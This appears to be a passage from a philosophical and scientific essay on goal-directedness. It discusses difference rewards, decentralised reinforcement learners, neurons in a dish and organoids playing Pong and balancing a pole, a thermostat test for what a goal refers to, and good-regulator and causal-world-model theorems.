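Backpropagation, which sends back the error signals used in gradient descent, avoids most of that noise because each unit gets its own signal. In the example with $N$ units, each unit's signal would reflect exactly what that unit added, however large $N$ is. But calculating these signals requires every step between the unit and the final score to be known and smooth, and results in the world don't come with derivatives. Williams showed how to combine backpropagation with learning from reward. If only a network's output units behave randomly, they can learn from the correlation between their actions and the reward, while backpropagation carries their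 signals back to the units inside. Kostas and colleagues note that researchers have since applied his rule mainly to networks whose inner units are not random.

Both methods serve a global objective, but they differ in how much information about it each part receives. The brain may use both kinds of signal, since there is evidence from MIT that individual neurons receive feedback suited to them.

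### Rewarding each part for the difference it makes

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a way to make a shared reward more specific without backpropagation. Their difference reward pays each component the total result minus what the total would have been without it:

$$D_i = G - G_{\text{without } i}.$$

One form of it is the "wonderful life utility", which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* likens to the change in the total if the component "had never existed". The name comes from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him.

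Suppose two robots are both working on task A, which is worth 10 in total whether one or both do it. Task B is worth 4, and no robot is doing it.

| Robots' tasks | Total | Equal shares of each task | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| One at A, one at B | 14 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Both at B | 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

If robots working on the same task split its value equally, both stay at A, because moving to B would cut a robot's reward from 5 to 4. Under difference rewards, a robot at A gets nothing while the other is there, since the task would get done without it. It gets 4 for moving to B, so one robot moves and the total rises to 14. Neither robot can then increase its reward by moving. The robots have to take turns, as Hopfield's units do, because if both moved at once, neither would be left working on A.

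This works because $G_{\text{without } i}$ doesn't depend on what robot $i$ does. Any move by the robot therefore changes its reward and the total by the same amount, so the total is the game's potential. Wolpert and Tumer call rewards "factored" when a component can't raise its own reward while lowering the total.

Rewarding each robot with the whole total would also be factored, and would also send one of them to B. The difference reward has the advantage of removing much of the noise from the other components. In the example with $N$ units, a unit's difference reward is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't, and with a baseline of ½ its weight changes by exactly ¼ every time. If the components interacted more, some noise would remain. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes the difference reward as usually far easier to learn from than a common one, though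 in general no factored reward can remove the noise for every component at once. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that common rewards do especially poorly in large groups.

The designer can also subtract the average total over the component's possible actions from the actual total. For a robot that is equally likely to choose A or B while the other stays at A, that average is 12, so staying earns −2 and moving earns +2. Wolpert and Tumer call this the "aristocrat utility". It is even easier to learn from but usually harder to calculate.

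A difference reward compares the global result with what would have happened without a given component. A component that sees only its own inputs can't work this out, so the calculation has to be done elsewhere. It sometimes takes little information, because the terms that the component doesn't affect cancel and can be left out. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that giving the routers in a large computer network a common reward, by contrast, means sending every router the throughput of the entire network at each step. A difference reward still depends on other components and on the environment, so it isn't a local objective, but the part of the global objective that the component can change.

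### Neurons with interests of their own

In *Giving Up Control: Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Ott (2020) criticises training a whole network on one objective. Like Klopf, Ott argues that intelligence comes from neurons that compete and cooperate while they each pursue their own objective. In Ott's model, each neuron is a reinforcement learner that receives only its own inputs and selects whether to fire. The network's task is to balance a pole on a moving cart.

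All neurons receive a reward for keeping the pole up. Ott adds four others:

- A neuron gains by firing and loses by staying silent.
- It loses if it is always active or always silent.
- It gains by being active when the right proportion of the population is active.
- It gains when its firing correctly predicts that the next neuron will fire.

The first two are local objectives. The other two, strictly speaking, aren't, because they depend on what other neurons do, but none of the four refers to the pole.

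Ott counted how many attempts networks of different depths needed to reach a set standard, averaging ten runs for each depth and stopping any run that reached 20,000 attempts.

| Rewards | 1 layer | 2 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole only | 7,691 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pole and the four others | 1,480 | 1,910 | 4,824 |

The extra rewards made a large difference, and the deeper networks never reached the standard without them. But Ott did not report a network that learned from the four other rewards alone. A third set of networks began with only those four, but also received the pole reward after 1,000 attempts. The results suggest that near-local objectives can help networks learn from a global one, perhaps by keeping neurons from falling permanently silent or firing all the time, but they don't show that such objectives could replace it. Ott calls the results very preliminary.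 Each "neuron" was also a deep neural network, so these parts were far from simple.

The extra rewards also remove the coagent theorem's guarantee. Because different neurons receive different total rewards, their changes need no longer add up to a step towards keeping the pole upright for longer. A neuron might get its highest total from a pattern of firing that lets the pole drop a little sooner.

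### Selling the next step

In the society of Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, most agents earn their living from other agents. Each agent can do only one thing, such as moving a robot one step to the right. At every step, the agents bid for the right to act. The winner pays for that right, acts, keeps any reward from the environment, and sells the new situation to whoever wins the next auction. Its profit is

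$$\text{reward} + \gamma \times \text{next winning bid} - \text{price paid}.$$

The idea goes back to John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade algorithm. Chang and colleagues added a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An agent's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best bid is what winning is worth to it.

Suppose a robot has to move right along a row of squares to reach a goal worth 0.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. On the last square before the goal, moving right is worth 0.8, so the agent that moves right bids 0.8. One square earlier, the same move leads to a situation that will sell for 0.8, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One square before that, it is worth about 0.65. On the square where moving right is worth 0.72, moving left leads to a situation that sells for only 0.65, so it is worth about 0.58. The agent that moves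 right outbids the one that moves left on every square, and the robot reaches the goal even though most of the winning moves bring no reward from the environment.

Chang and colleagues proved that agents are in a Nash equilibrium when each bids the true long-term value of its action, and that these bids produce the best behaviour for the whole society. The proof doesn't guarantee that agents will find this equilibrium. If winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, it is also an equilibrium for the first to bid 100 and the second to bid 0. The worse agent wins and pays nothing, while the better one would have to pay 100 to take its place. To make this less likely, Chang and colleagues gave every agent a clone with the same ability. The clones push agents to bid accurately during learning, but they don't rule out such equilibria, because a bid of 100 would deter them too.

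Clones also help to match what the seller receives to what the buyer pays. If the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, the seller gets money that nobody has spent. With clones, the two highest bids should be equal. In practice the bids were partly random, so the version that worked best also paid the seller only what the buyer paid. That version still needed clones, because without them the second-highest bid was too low and prices along the row fell almost to zero.

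In another test, the agents controlled ready-made skills for opening a door and reaching a green or a blue goal. When Chang and colleagues moved the reward from the green goal to the blue one, the society adapted faster than a single learner that chose among the same skills. Fewer of the society's weights changed, and by smaller amounts. They think this is because each agent learns separately from its own transactions, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

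Chang and colleagues use "local" to mean that an agent deals only with its trading partners and considers only its immediate profit. The bidders see the full state of the environment, which is more than a neuron would see. Their profit also depends on other agents' bids and ultimately on the reward, which reaches most agents only as a price, so their objective isn't strictly local either. When Chang and colleagues paid sellers the highest bid but charged buyers the second-highest, prices lost this connection to the reward. The agent that moved left began to outbid the one that moved right, even with clones, although the goal was still to the right.

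## Do neurons grown in a dish pursue a goal when connected to a game?

The learning units in the last section were all simulated, and their designers chose their learning rules. Neurons grown in a dish don't need designed rules because they fire and change their synapses much as neurons normally do. They have no muscles or sense organs and nothing to seek, but experimenters can connect them to a computer that provides a body and an environment, then test whether their behaviour becomes goal-directed.

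Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected neurons grown in a dish to the arcade game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. They called the system DishBrain and described it in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*.

### A culture at the controls

Some cultures came from the cortex of mouse embryos, with about 800,000 cells per chip. Others were human neurons derived from stem cells, with about a million cells per chip. The cells grew in a thin layer over about 26,000 electrodes. The computer could record from 1,024 of these at a time and used eight to stimulate the culture.

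The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which of the eight electrodes delivered pulses. As the ball approached, the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second. Every 10 milliseconds, the computer compared the firing in two sets of "motor regions" elsewhere on the chip. It moved the paddle up if the first set was more active and down if the second was. The regions were in the same places on every chip, so each culture had to adapt its activity to them.

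After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random electrodes and random times, at twice the voltage. The computer then paused for four seconds and launched the ball in a random direction.

Kagan and colleagues measured the average rally length, the number of hits before a miss, and compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. They made the same comparison for living cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, for chips that held only growth medium, and for a simulated paddle that moved at random.

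| Group | Sessions | Change in rally length |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | Longer ($t = 6.15$, $p \approx 5\times10^{-8}$) |
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | Longer ($t = 10.44$, $p \approx 4\times10^{-19}$) |
| Living cultures without stimulation (20) | 42 | No significant increase |
| Growth medium only (6 chips) | 80 | No significant increase |
| Random paddle | 38 | No significant increase |

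In the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of neurons outperformed every control group. The human neurons started out worse than the mouse neurons, the chips without cells and the random paddle, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The tiny p-value for their improvement (the probability of seeing so large a change by chance) is also misleading, because it is the value a t-test gives for 138 independent sessions. The sessions came from only 11 cultures, and those with the same culture probably resemble one another.

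The effect still seems to require living neurons that receive stimulation. Kidney cells, which don't fire, showed no improvement. The random paddle moved the most, but this didn't help it hit the ball. The learning was also short-lived, as the cultures seemed to start again at each new session.

### Hitting the ball or making the input predictable

Kagan and colleagues based the feedback on the free energy principle, a theory developed by one of them, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, rather than assuming that the cultures were trying to hit the ball. According to this theory, any system that keeps itself separate from its surroundings tends to reduce its prediction error, either by changing its predictions or by acting to make its input easier to predict. The theories of sensory neurons discussed earlier allow only the first option, but a culture that moves a paddle can do both.

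On this hypothesis, the culture needs no representation of a ball or a score. Misses lead to noise and hits to regular pulses, so a culture that acts to make its input predictable will end up hitting the ball. A culture that was trying to hit the ball would do the same. An experimenter could distinguish between the two by swapping the feedback, so that hits led to noise and misses to regular pulses. A culture that seeks predictable input should then learn to miss. None of Kagan and colleagues' conditions included this swap.

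They did vary the feedback in a second experiment with 486 sessions. In one condition, silence replaced both the regular pulses and the noise, though the ball still restarted in a random direction after a miss. In another, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Rallies grew longer over a session only with the original feedback ($t = 7.48$, $p \approx 2\times10^{-12}$). The cultures that received silence did not improve significantly, but in the last fifteen minutes they did better than those in the bounce condition.

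This ranking fits the hypothesis. Noise is the least predictable result of a miss, a random restart is somewhat unpredictable, and a ball that keeps bouncing is predictable whatever the culture does. But the poor results without feedback would also fit almost any theory of learning from consequences.

Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' firing, a measure of its irregularity, as a stand-in for surprise. Entropy rose after random feedback, as they had predicted. But it rose even higher after silence, although silence produced less learning. They describe their evidence as supportive but not conclusive.

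### Plasticity and decoding

The two kinds of feedback differed in voltage, duration and rhythm as well as in predictability. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary plasticity might explain the learning. The rapid pulses after a hit could stabilise the connections that had just been active, and the noise after a miss could disrupt the activity pattern that led to it. Successful patterns would then last longer than unsuccessful ones, even if no part of the culture predicted anything. The feedback would act much like the shared reward in Williams's rule.

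The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, favoured an explanation of this kind. It also objected that Pong was only a metaphor, since a programmer could display the same inputs and outputs in hundreds of other ways. That is true of the picture on the screen, which the culture has no access to. But the program also determines how each burst of firing affects the next stimulus the culture receives, and these effects would be different in a different game.

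The way the computer read the neurons' activity could also have made the cultures look more capable than they were. In a pilot study, an algorithm tried several ways of assigning regions of the chip to "up" and "down", and favoured those that produced more hits. Kagan and colleagues adopted the layout it had selected most often. They also found that their software had sometimes recorded its own stimulation as neural activity, and they replaced the faulty filter before the main experiment.

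The layout was fixed, so it can't explain why a culture's score rose during a session, although a favourable layout might raise the score overall. The computer also applied a multiplier to each motor region to compensate for uneven firing. If the multipliers took a few minutes to settle, they could have produced some improvement by themselves, but the unstimulated cultures would then probably have improved too. When activity in the two regions was too uneven, cultures did no better than the controls. Decoding therefore seems to have made the task possible for some cultures without accounting for all of the learning.

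### The dispute over "sentience"

The word "sentience" in the paper's title caused more argument than the results did. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers discussed why many scientists reacted badly to the paper while press coverage was favourable. They considered the paper's terms unsupported, said it oversold the work and pointed to earlier studies that its introduction left out. They also worried that misunderstandings would distort the ethical debate.

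In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had meant "sentience" in a modest, technical sense. The original paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They noted that researchers had collected at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and that their own usage agreed with many of these. They accepted that their introduction had omitted the earlier studies, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

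Defining "sentience" answers the charge that the claim is false, but the title is still misleading because most readers take the word to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment didn't test. The 40 artificial coagents that learned to walk a simulated ant would probably also meet the technical definition. Kagan and colleagues describe the behaviour better in their conclusion, as "externally defined goal-directed behavior".

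### Organoids that balance a pole

An experiment with brain organoids, small three-dimensional pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, shows more clearly how a goal can come from outside the tissue. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (preprint 2024, *Cell Reports* 2026), Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave mouse organoids the same task as Ott's networks, balancing a simulated pole on a moving cart.

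Two input neurons each received about one pulse per second when the pole was vertical. As the pole leaned to one side, the rate at one input rose towards nine pulses per second and the rate at the other fell slightly. The difference in firing between two output neurons set the force on the cart. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees.

The experimenters stimulated each candidate neuron 50 times to find out which others responded, and preferred inputs with strong, direct effects on the outputs. If the pole never stayed up for more than ten seconds in the first round of play, they chose different neurons. This selection could explain much of the success at balancing the pole. If the input that signals a lean to the left excites the output that pushes the cart left, the connection already corrects the lean, as the crossed wires turn Braitenberg's vehicle towards the lamp.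 The strength of the direct connections before training accounted for about 45% of the variation in the experiments' best performance.

Training took place only between attempts. If the last five attempts had been shorter on average than the last twenty, the computer could stimulate a few other neurons for 0.3 seconds. In one condition it did nothing, and in another it stimulated five neurons at random. In the "adaptive" condition, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose two neurons to stimulate.

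The algorithm kept a value for each option, based on how long the pole stayed up after the computer had used it. If an option has a value of 15 seconds and the next attempt with it lasts 25, the algorithm moves the value 30% of the way towards 25, to 18. It picks options in proportion to their values, so it will now pick this one 1.8 times as often as an option with a value of 10. The computer thus handles the credit assignment by learning which stimulation tends to help. It doesn't calculate what any neuron in the organoid contributed, and the organoid never receives the score.

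Each round consisted of about 15 minutes of play followed by 45 minutes of rest. Robbins and colleagues counted a round as proficient if at least a tenth of its attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1% of results from simulated random controllers. They had reason to be strict, since they cite a report that even an inanimate hydrogel can seem to learn Pong. The preprint gives these results:

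| Training | Rounds | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive throughout | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports 46% for adaptive training and 4.5% for random training. But the 46% comes from experiments that used adaptive training throughout, while the random rounds alternated with other conditions. The preprint's figures of 22.8% and 4.4% are a fairer comparison, and the difference is still large ($p \approx 0.001$). This comparison doesn't completely isolate the benefit of the algorithm's choices, because random training stimulated five neurons and adaptive training only two. Stimulating random pairs of neurons would have removed that difference.

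After the 45-minute rest, performance returned to its starting level. The neuroscientist Keith Hengen, who was not involved, told UC Santa Cruz that the tissue has no dopamine, no body to sustain and "no goals to pursue". Yet the algorithm is inactive during an attempt, so the organoid's activity has to correct the pole's lean. While it succeeds, the organoid and cart together show goal-directed behaviour in the minimal sense, because they bring the pole back towards vertical from either side.

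### Where the goals came from

In the pole-balancing experiment, the experimenters supplied the goal by programming the algorithm to favour stimulation that led to longer attempts. If they had programmed it to favour shorter ones, the same tissue, with the same local rules, would have received whatever stimulation made the pole fall sooner.

The source of the goal is less clear in DishBrain. If Friston's theory is right, the cultures already tended to seek predictable input, and the experimenters directed that tendency at the ball by deciding what would follow a hit. If ordinary plasticity explains the result, the cultures contributed only their ability to change. In both cases, the experimenters made hitting the ball count as success. A 2025 follow-up, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares how fast DishBrain cultures and artificial reinforcement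 learners learn, but learning speed can't show what a culture is seeking.

Engineers had supplied goals in similar ways long before. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* describes a robotic drawing arm controlled by cultured neurons. A computer compared the arm's movements with the desired ones and adjusted the training stimuli. Another system used data on a simulated aircraft's path to determine how to stimulate the culture steering it. The more recent *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* describes work in which human brain organoids receive a preset pattern of light whenever a four-legged robot detects an obstacle about 25 cm away.

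Some organoid experiments don't involve a goal. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, researchers use organoids' responses to classify Braille letters, but the responses don't affect which stimuli the organoids receive next. The researchers therefore present the work as a study of encoding and decoding, and leave learning from feedback to future work.

In one older experiment, the experimenters set no goal and gave no training signal. Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi and colleagues connected a mobile robot to the brainstem of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, through circuits that normally help the fish keep its balance. They then changed the sensitivity of the robot's sensors on one side. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (Chao, Bakkum and Potter, 2008) reports that the brainstem tended to compensate for the imbalance and that the robot's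 behaviour changed over the long term. Braitenberg's vehicle could not recover in this way when tape covered one of its sensors. The brainstem could probably do so because the lamprey's evolution and development had already wired these circuits to keep a body balanced. Cells lose their original wiring when experimenters separate them and spread them over a chip.

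## What makes a system's goal refer to the world?

A DishBrain culture that hits the ball may be seeking only predictable input. The same doubt applies to a thermostat, which is easier to examine. Suppose a candle burning beneath a thermostat set to 20°C warms its sensor to 5 degrees above room temperature. The heater stays off until the room cools to 15°C, when the sensor reads 20, and the thermostat then holds the room at 15. It is failing if its goal is a room at 20°C, but succeeding if its goal is a sensor reading of 20.

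In normal use, nobody could tell whether a thermostat's goal refers to its temperature reading or to the room temperature, because the two rise and fall together. An experimenter can find out by changing one without the other.

| Intervention | Reading | Room | Thermostat's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | Falls | Cools | Heats until both return to 20 |
| Put a candle under the sensor | Rises | Unchanged at first | Lets the room cool until the reading returns to 20 |
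| Open a window but keep the sensor at 20 | Unchanged | Cools | None |

Opening a window shows that the thermostat regulates something, but not whether it regulates the room's temperature or the sensor's reading. The other two interventions show that it returns the reading to the set temperature even when this makes the room too hot or too cold, and that it doesn't heat a cold room if the reading already matches the set temperature. By this test, its goal is to keep the reading at the set temperature.

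The test also works inside a body. Mammals have temperature-sensitive cells at the base of the brain, and in 1938 Horace Magoun and colleagues warmed this region directly in cats. The cats panted, even though the rest of their bodies was not too hot. But mammals don't rely only on that region. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) discusses a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. If the cow responded only to its blood temperature, its blood would have to cool before its body produced more heat. Instead, its skin detects the cold air and its body responds, so its blood gets warmer without cooling first.

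No system can pass the test if the experimenter controls every signal it receives. A person in a perfect simulation of a warm room would not light the stove either, even though people want warm rooms and not just sensations of warmth. A fair test must leave the system some evidence of the real temperature. A person who sees frost on the window and a thermometer reading 20 will look for the candle and move it. The thermostat's only evidence is its sensor, so its state would be the same in a warm room as in a cold room with a warm sensor.

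The experimenter can also give the system control of the candle. If candles are cheaper than heating, a system that seeks only a reading of 20 should light one under its own sensor, while a system that seeks a warm room shouldn't, even if it can predict that doing so would bring the reading to 20.

### Feedback and extra sensors

A feedback loop through the environment isn't enough to make a system's goal refer to the world. The thermostat has such a loop, but its goal doesn't refer to the world. The controller neuron described by Moore and colleagues can also have a feedback loop through the environment, but its target is still its own input.

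A system can sometimes pursue a goal in the world without feedback. Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter who shoots at a pheasant and can't correct the shot once it has left the gun. They consider feedback an inferior way to regulate because it acts only after an error occurs, so some error always remains. A regulator that detects the cause of a disturbance could in principle prevent the error. But a system that gets no signal from its results can't recover from a disturbance it failed to anticipate, and goal-directed behaviour includes such recovery.

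Adding sensors can improve the thermostat. Suppose it has three in different parts of the room, and a candle raises the reading of one by 6 degrees. If the thermostat averages the readings, the average is 2 degrees too high and the room settles at 18. If it uses the middle reading, the room stays at 20, so this design passes a test that the original thermostat failed. But if candles heat two of the sensors, the room will still cool to 14. However many sensors an engineer adds, a sceptic can say that the goal is only a certain pattern of readings.

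In *Misrepresentation* (1986), the philosopher Fred Dretske uses the example of a marine bacterium from the northern hemisphere that contains tiny magnets. They pull it towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. A bar magnet held above the water leads it up to the surface, where it dies. It is unclear whether the bacterium has made a mistake about oxygen or has correctly followed the magnetic field.

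Dretske thought that learning could settle whether a system's goal refers to the temperature of a room or only to its sensor readings. A system with fixed sensors may respond only to a pattern of readings, but a system that learns can start to use new signs of cold, such as frost on a window or a shivering visitor. No fixed list then covers all the signals it comes to use over time, but they all indicate that the room is cold.

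This works only if something other than the old sensor guides the learning. Suppose the candle has been burning all along, and the thermostat learns what frost means by recording the sensor's reading whenever frost appears. It will learn that frost goes with a reading of 20, and will treat a frosty room as warm enough. Some consequence of the real cold, such as a burst pipe or a complaint, would have to correct it.

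### What a history of selection or learning adds

Dretske and another philosopher, Ruth Millikan, held that an internal state's history determines what it is about. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske started from the fact that many things carry information but can't be wrong, such as tree rings, which indicate a tree's age. He argued that a state can be wrong once it has the function of indicating something, and that it gets this function when learning connects it to a movement because of what it indicates. Suppose an animal learns to reach whenever a certain state is active, because that state indicates food and reaching then brings food. The state acquires the function of indicating food, and it is wrong if it becomes active when there is no food.

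In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan explains what a state is about by looking at the mechanisms that use it. The state is about whatever condition had to hold for those mechanisms to do what natural selection favoured them for doing. It can be an unreliable sign of that condition and still be about it. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Most of these alarms may be false, but the slap still means danger, because diving helped beavers survive only when there was danger.

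The usual test case is a frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts described nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. A frog will snap at such an object whether or not it is an insect, and will starve among dead flies that don't move. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the state that triggers the snap is about food, but not if that state is about small, dark, moving things.

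For Millikan, the state is about food, because the frog's ancestors benefited from snapping only when they swallowed something nutritious. Dretske has more difficulty, since in an ordinary pond the state indicates both flies and dark moving dots. He also thought the state's content can't explain why this particular frog snaps, because the frog's wiring is inherited, not learned. Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection doesn't settle which description is right. Where every dark moving dot is a fly, frogs that snap at dots and frogs that snap at flies leave equally many descendants. Millikan's reply seems better to me on one relevant point, which is that only one of the descriptions explains why there were descendants, since frogs live on nutrients and not on darkness or movement.

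The thermostat test gives a different result for the frog, which snaps at moving pellets and ignores motionless flies. The two results are compatible. The frog's history explains why frogs snap at all and why we call a swallowed pellet a mistake, whereas the test predicts what a frog will do in surroundings its ancestors never encountered.

A thermostat also has a history, since engineers designed it to keep rooms warm. On a historical account, its purpose is to keep the room warm, and the candle makes it fail. The thermostat does not correct this failure, so being selected or designed for an effect in the world does not ensure that a system will correct that effect when its signals are wrong.

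Whether a goal requires such a history depends on what we use the word "goal" for. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" has no history, so on Millikan's account none of its states is about anything. It would still move the candle away from a thermometer, just as Davidson would, and treating it as wanting a warm room would help predict its next action.

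### Guidance by a larger field

Other philosophers of biology look to a system's present surroundings instead of its past. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that a goal-directed entity always moves within a field, a larger physical structure that guides it. Their main example is a dung beetle leaving a dung pile with a ball of dung that other beetles might steal. Polarised light in the sky keeps the beetle on a straight course over stones and through grass. Beetles whose headshields block their view of the sky can't find their way from the pile.

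Their argument is partly about engineering. If a beetle had only a stored sequence of footsteps, a single stumble could put it permanently off course, because nothing in the sequence would show which way the beetle now faced. The sky shows this wherever the beetle ends up. Babcock and McShea make a similar argument about cells in an embryo. A cell's genes carry no information about what the embryo needs at that spot, but chemical gradients spanning many cells can guide a stray cell back.

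They distinguish goal-directedness from agency. A swimmer caught in a rip current moves away from the shore, as does a swimmer who wants to escape some noisy children. Both movements are goal-directed on their theory, but only the second swimmer acts as an agent, because the fields guiding that swimmer are inside the brain. These fields are states such as wanting quiet, which on their account are larger than the motor centres they control. Even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it towards the bottom, though it isn't an agent. A bacterium that swims towards food has a little agency.

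The theory describes well how a part with only local information can stay on course, since information about the larger situation has to reach it from somewhere. Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle, for example, gets its direction from the light around it. But the theory doesn't identify what a goal refers to. The sky guides the beetle, but its goal is to get away from the pile, which doesn't guide it. The sky can't fully determine the beetle's course, because it is the same for a beetle heading north as for one heading south. Babcock and McShea themselves mention neurons that seem to store a "celestial snapshot". The warm air around the thermostat's sensor guides it with or without the candle, and the theory gives no reason to call one case a success and the other a failure.

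### What the good regulator theorem proves

To pass the thermostat test, a system has to respond differently to a change in its sensor than to a change in the room. This suggests it needs a world model that predicts the effects of its actions. Researchers also use "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the systems that people call world models.

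A system can have a world model without having a goal about the world. A weather-forecasting program, for example, can have a good model of the atmosphere and no goal. A thermostat with a world model might still aim only for a reading of 20, and calculate that a candle by its sensor is the easiest way to get it. It is harder to determine whether a world model is necessary for a goal about the world, and several theorems address that question.

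The oldest is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. Let $s$ be an event in the regulated system and $r$ the regulator's response, which together produce an outcome $z = \psi(r,s)$. The frequencies of the events are fixed. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they are as consistent as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows some function $r = h(s)$, so it always responds to a given event in the same way.

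To prove this, suppose that in the same event the regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. If A occurs 60% of the time overall and B 40%, the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.97 bits. Choosing the first response more often, so that the frequencies become 70% and 30%, lowers it to about 0.88, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore uses only responses that lead to the same outcome in a given event. It can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which leaves a function from events to responses.

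The paper's title says that every good regulator "must be a model" of the system it regulates, and Conant and Ashby conclude that the brain must learn by building models of its environment. Their proof doesn't establish this. They acknowledge that an optimal regulator may not be a model if it isn't the simplest one. More importantly, the function $h$ could give the same response to every event, which would hardly be a model of anything. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that copied its input would also count as a model. He adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system, so there is no sensor that could be wrong. The proof also measures success by low entropy, which is odd for a thermostat, because a room always at 5°C has zero entropy. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the theorem correct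 but trivial, which seems fair.

### Two repairs of the theorem

Wentworth proves a stronger result by adding a delay. The regulator receives some information about the system, stores a summary of it, and later receives more information that determines which decision it faces. If the regulator makes optimal decisions and stores as little as possible, and the later decisions are varied enough, then its summary must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that the first information supports.

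For example, a caretaker reads the evening forecast and leaves a note for the night shift. If the night shift only has to decide whether to switch on the heating, and should do so when frost is more likely than not, the note can just record yes or no. But suppose they might also have to decide whether to spend £65 protecting a pipe that would cost £100 to repair after a frost. This is worth doing if the chance of frost is 70% but not if it is 60%, so the note has to show which it is. If every difference in probability could matter to some later decision, the note has to give the exact probabilities. Such a note is a real model, but a regulator must have one only if it is optimal and stores as little information as possible.

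*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops the demand for optimality and changes what "having a model" means. An observer chooses a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one set of states, all of them good, that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The theorem is that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently with its sensor readings, and always believing that its goal is satisfied.

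Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on at 20 degrees and off at 22, and the room warms by 1 degree per minute with the heater on and cools by 1 with it off. The room then cycles through 20, 21, 22 and 21 degrees. An observer can say the thermostat "believes" the room is at 20 or 21 when the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that a doorstop also has a model in this sense, though a trivial one.

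With the candle burning, the room cycles between 15 and 17. One observer can say that the thermostat wants the room to be between 20 and 22 and has a false belief about its temperature. Another can say that the thermostat wants only the reading to be in that range and has a true belief that the room is cold. The theorem allows both interpretations. Virgo and colleagues accept this because they think an observer attributes the good states and the beliefs to the agent. Their theorem therefore can't replace the thermostat test.

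### Robust agents and causal models

The thermostat test involves interventions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it chooses well after any "local" intervention. A local intervention changes a variable according to a rule that depends only on that variable, such as fixing its value or adding 5 to it. Putting a candle under a sensor is one example.

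They prove that the agent's choices under all such interventions, and all random mixtures of them, almost always determine the full causal model of the variables that affect its utility, including their probabilities and which of them cause which. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent switches from one choice to another.

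For instance, suppose an umbrella is worth 3 to someone if it rains and costs them 1 if it doesn't. The person is told that an experimenter will force rain with probability $q$ and otherwise set the barometer to "low" by hand. If the chance of rain in the second case is $p$, carrying the umbrella is worth

$$3q + (1-q)(4p-1)$$

on average. If the person starts to carry it when $q$ passes 1/6, this expression must be zero there, so $p$ is 0.1. If the switch happens at the same point when the experimenter sets the barometer to "high", then changing the barometer doesn't change the chance of rain. The person's choices have revealed a causal fact that ordinary weather records might hide, since in those records a low barometer goes with rain.

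The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. This excludes most actions, including heating a room. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such cases.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent has to do well after every local intervention on every relevant variable, though it may know which intervention has occurred.

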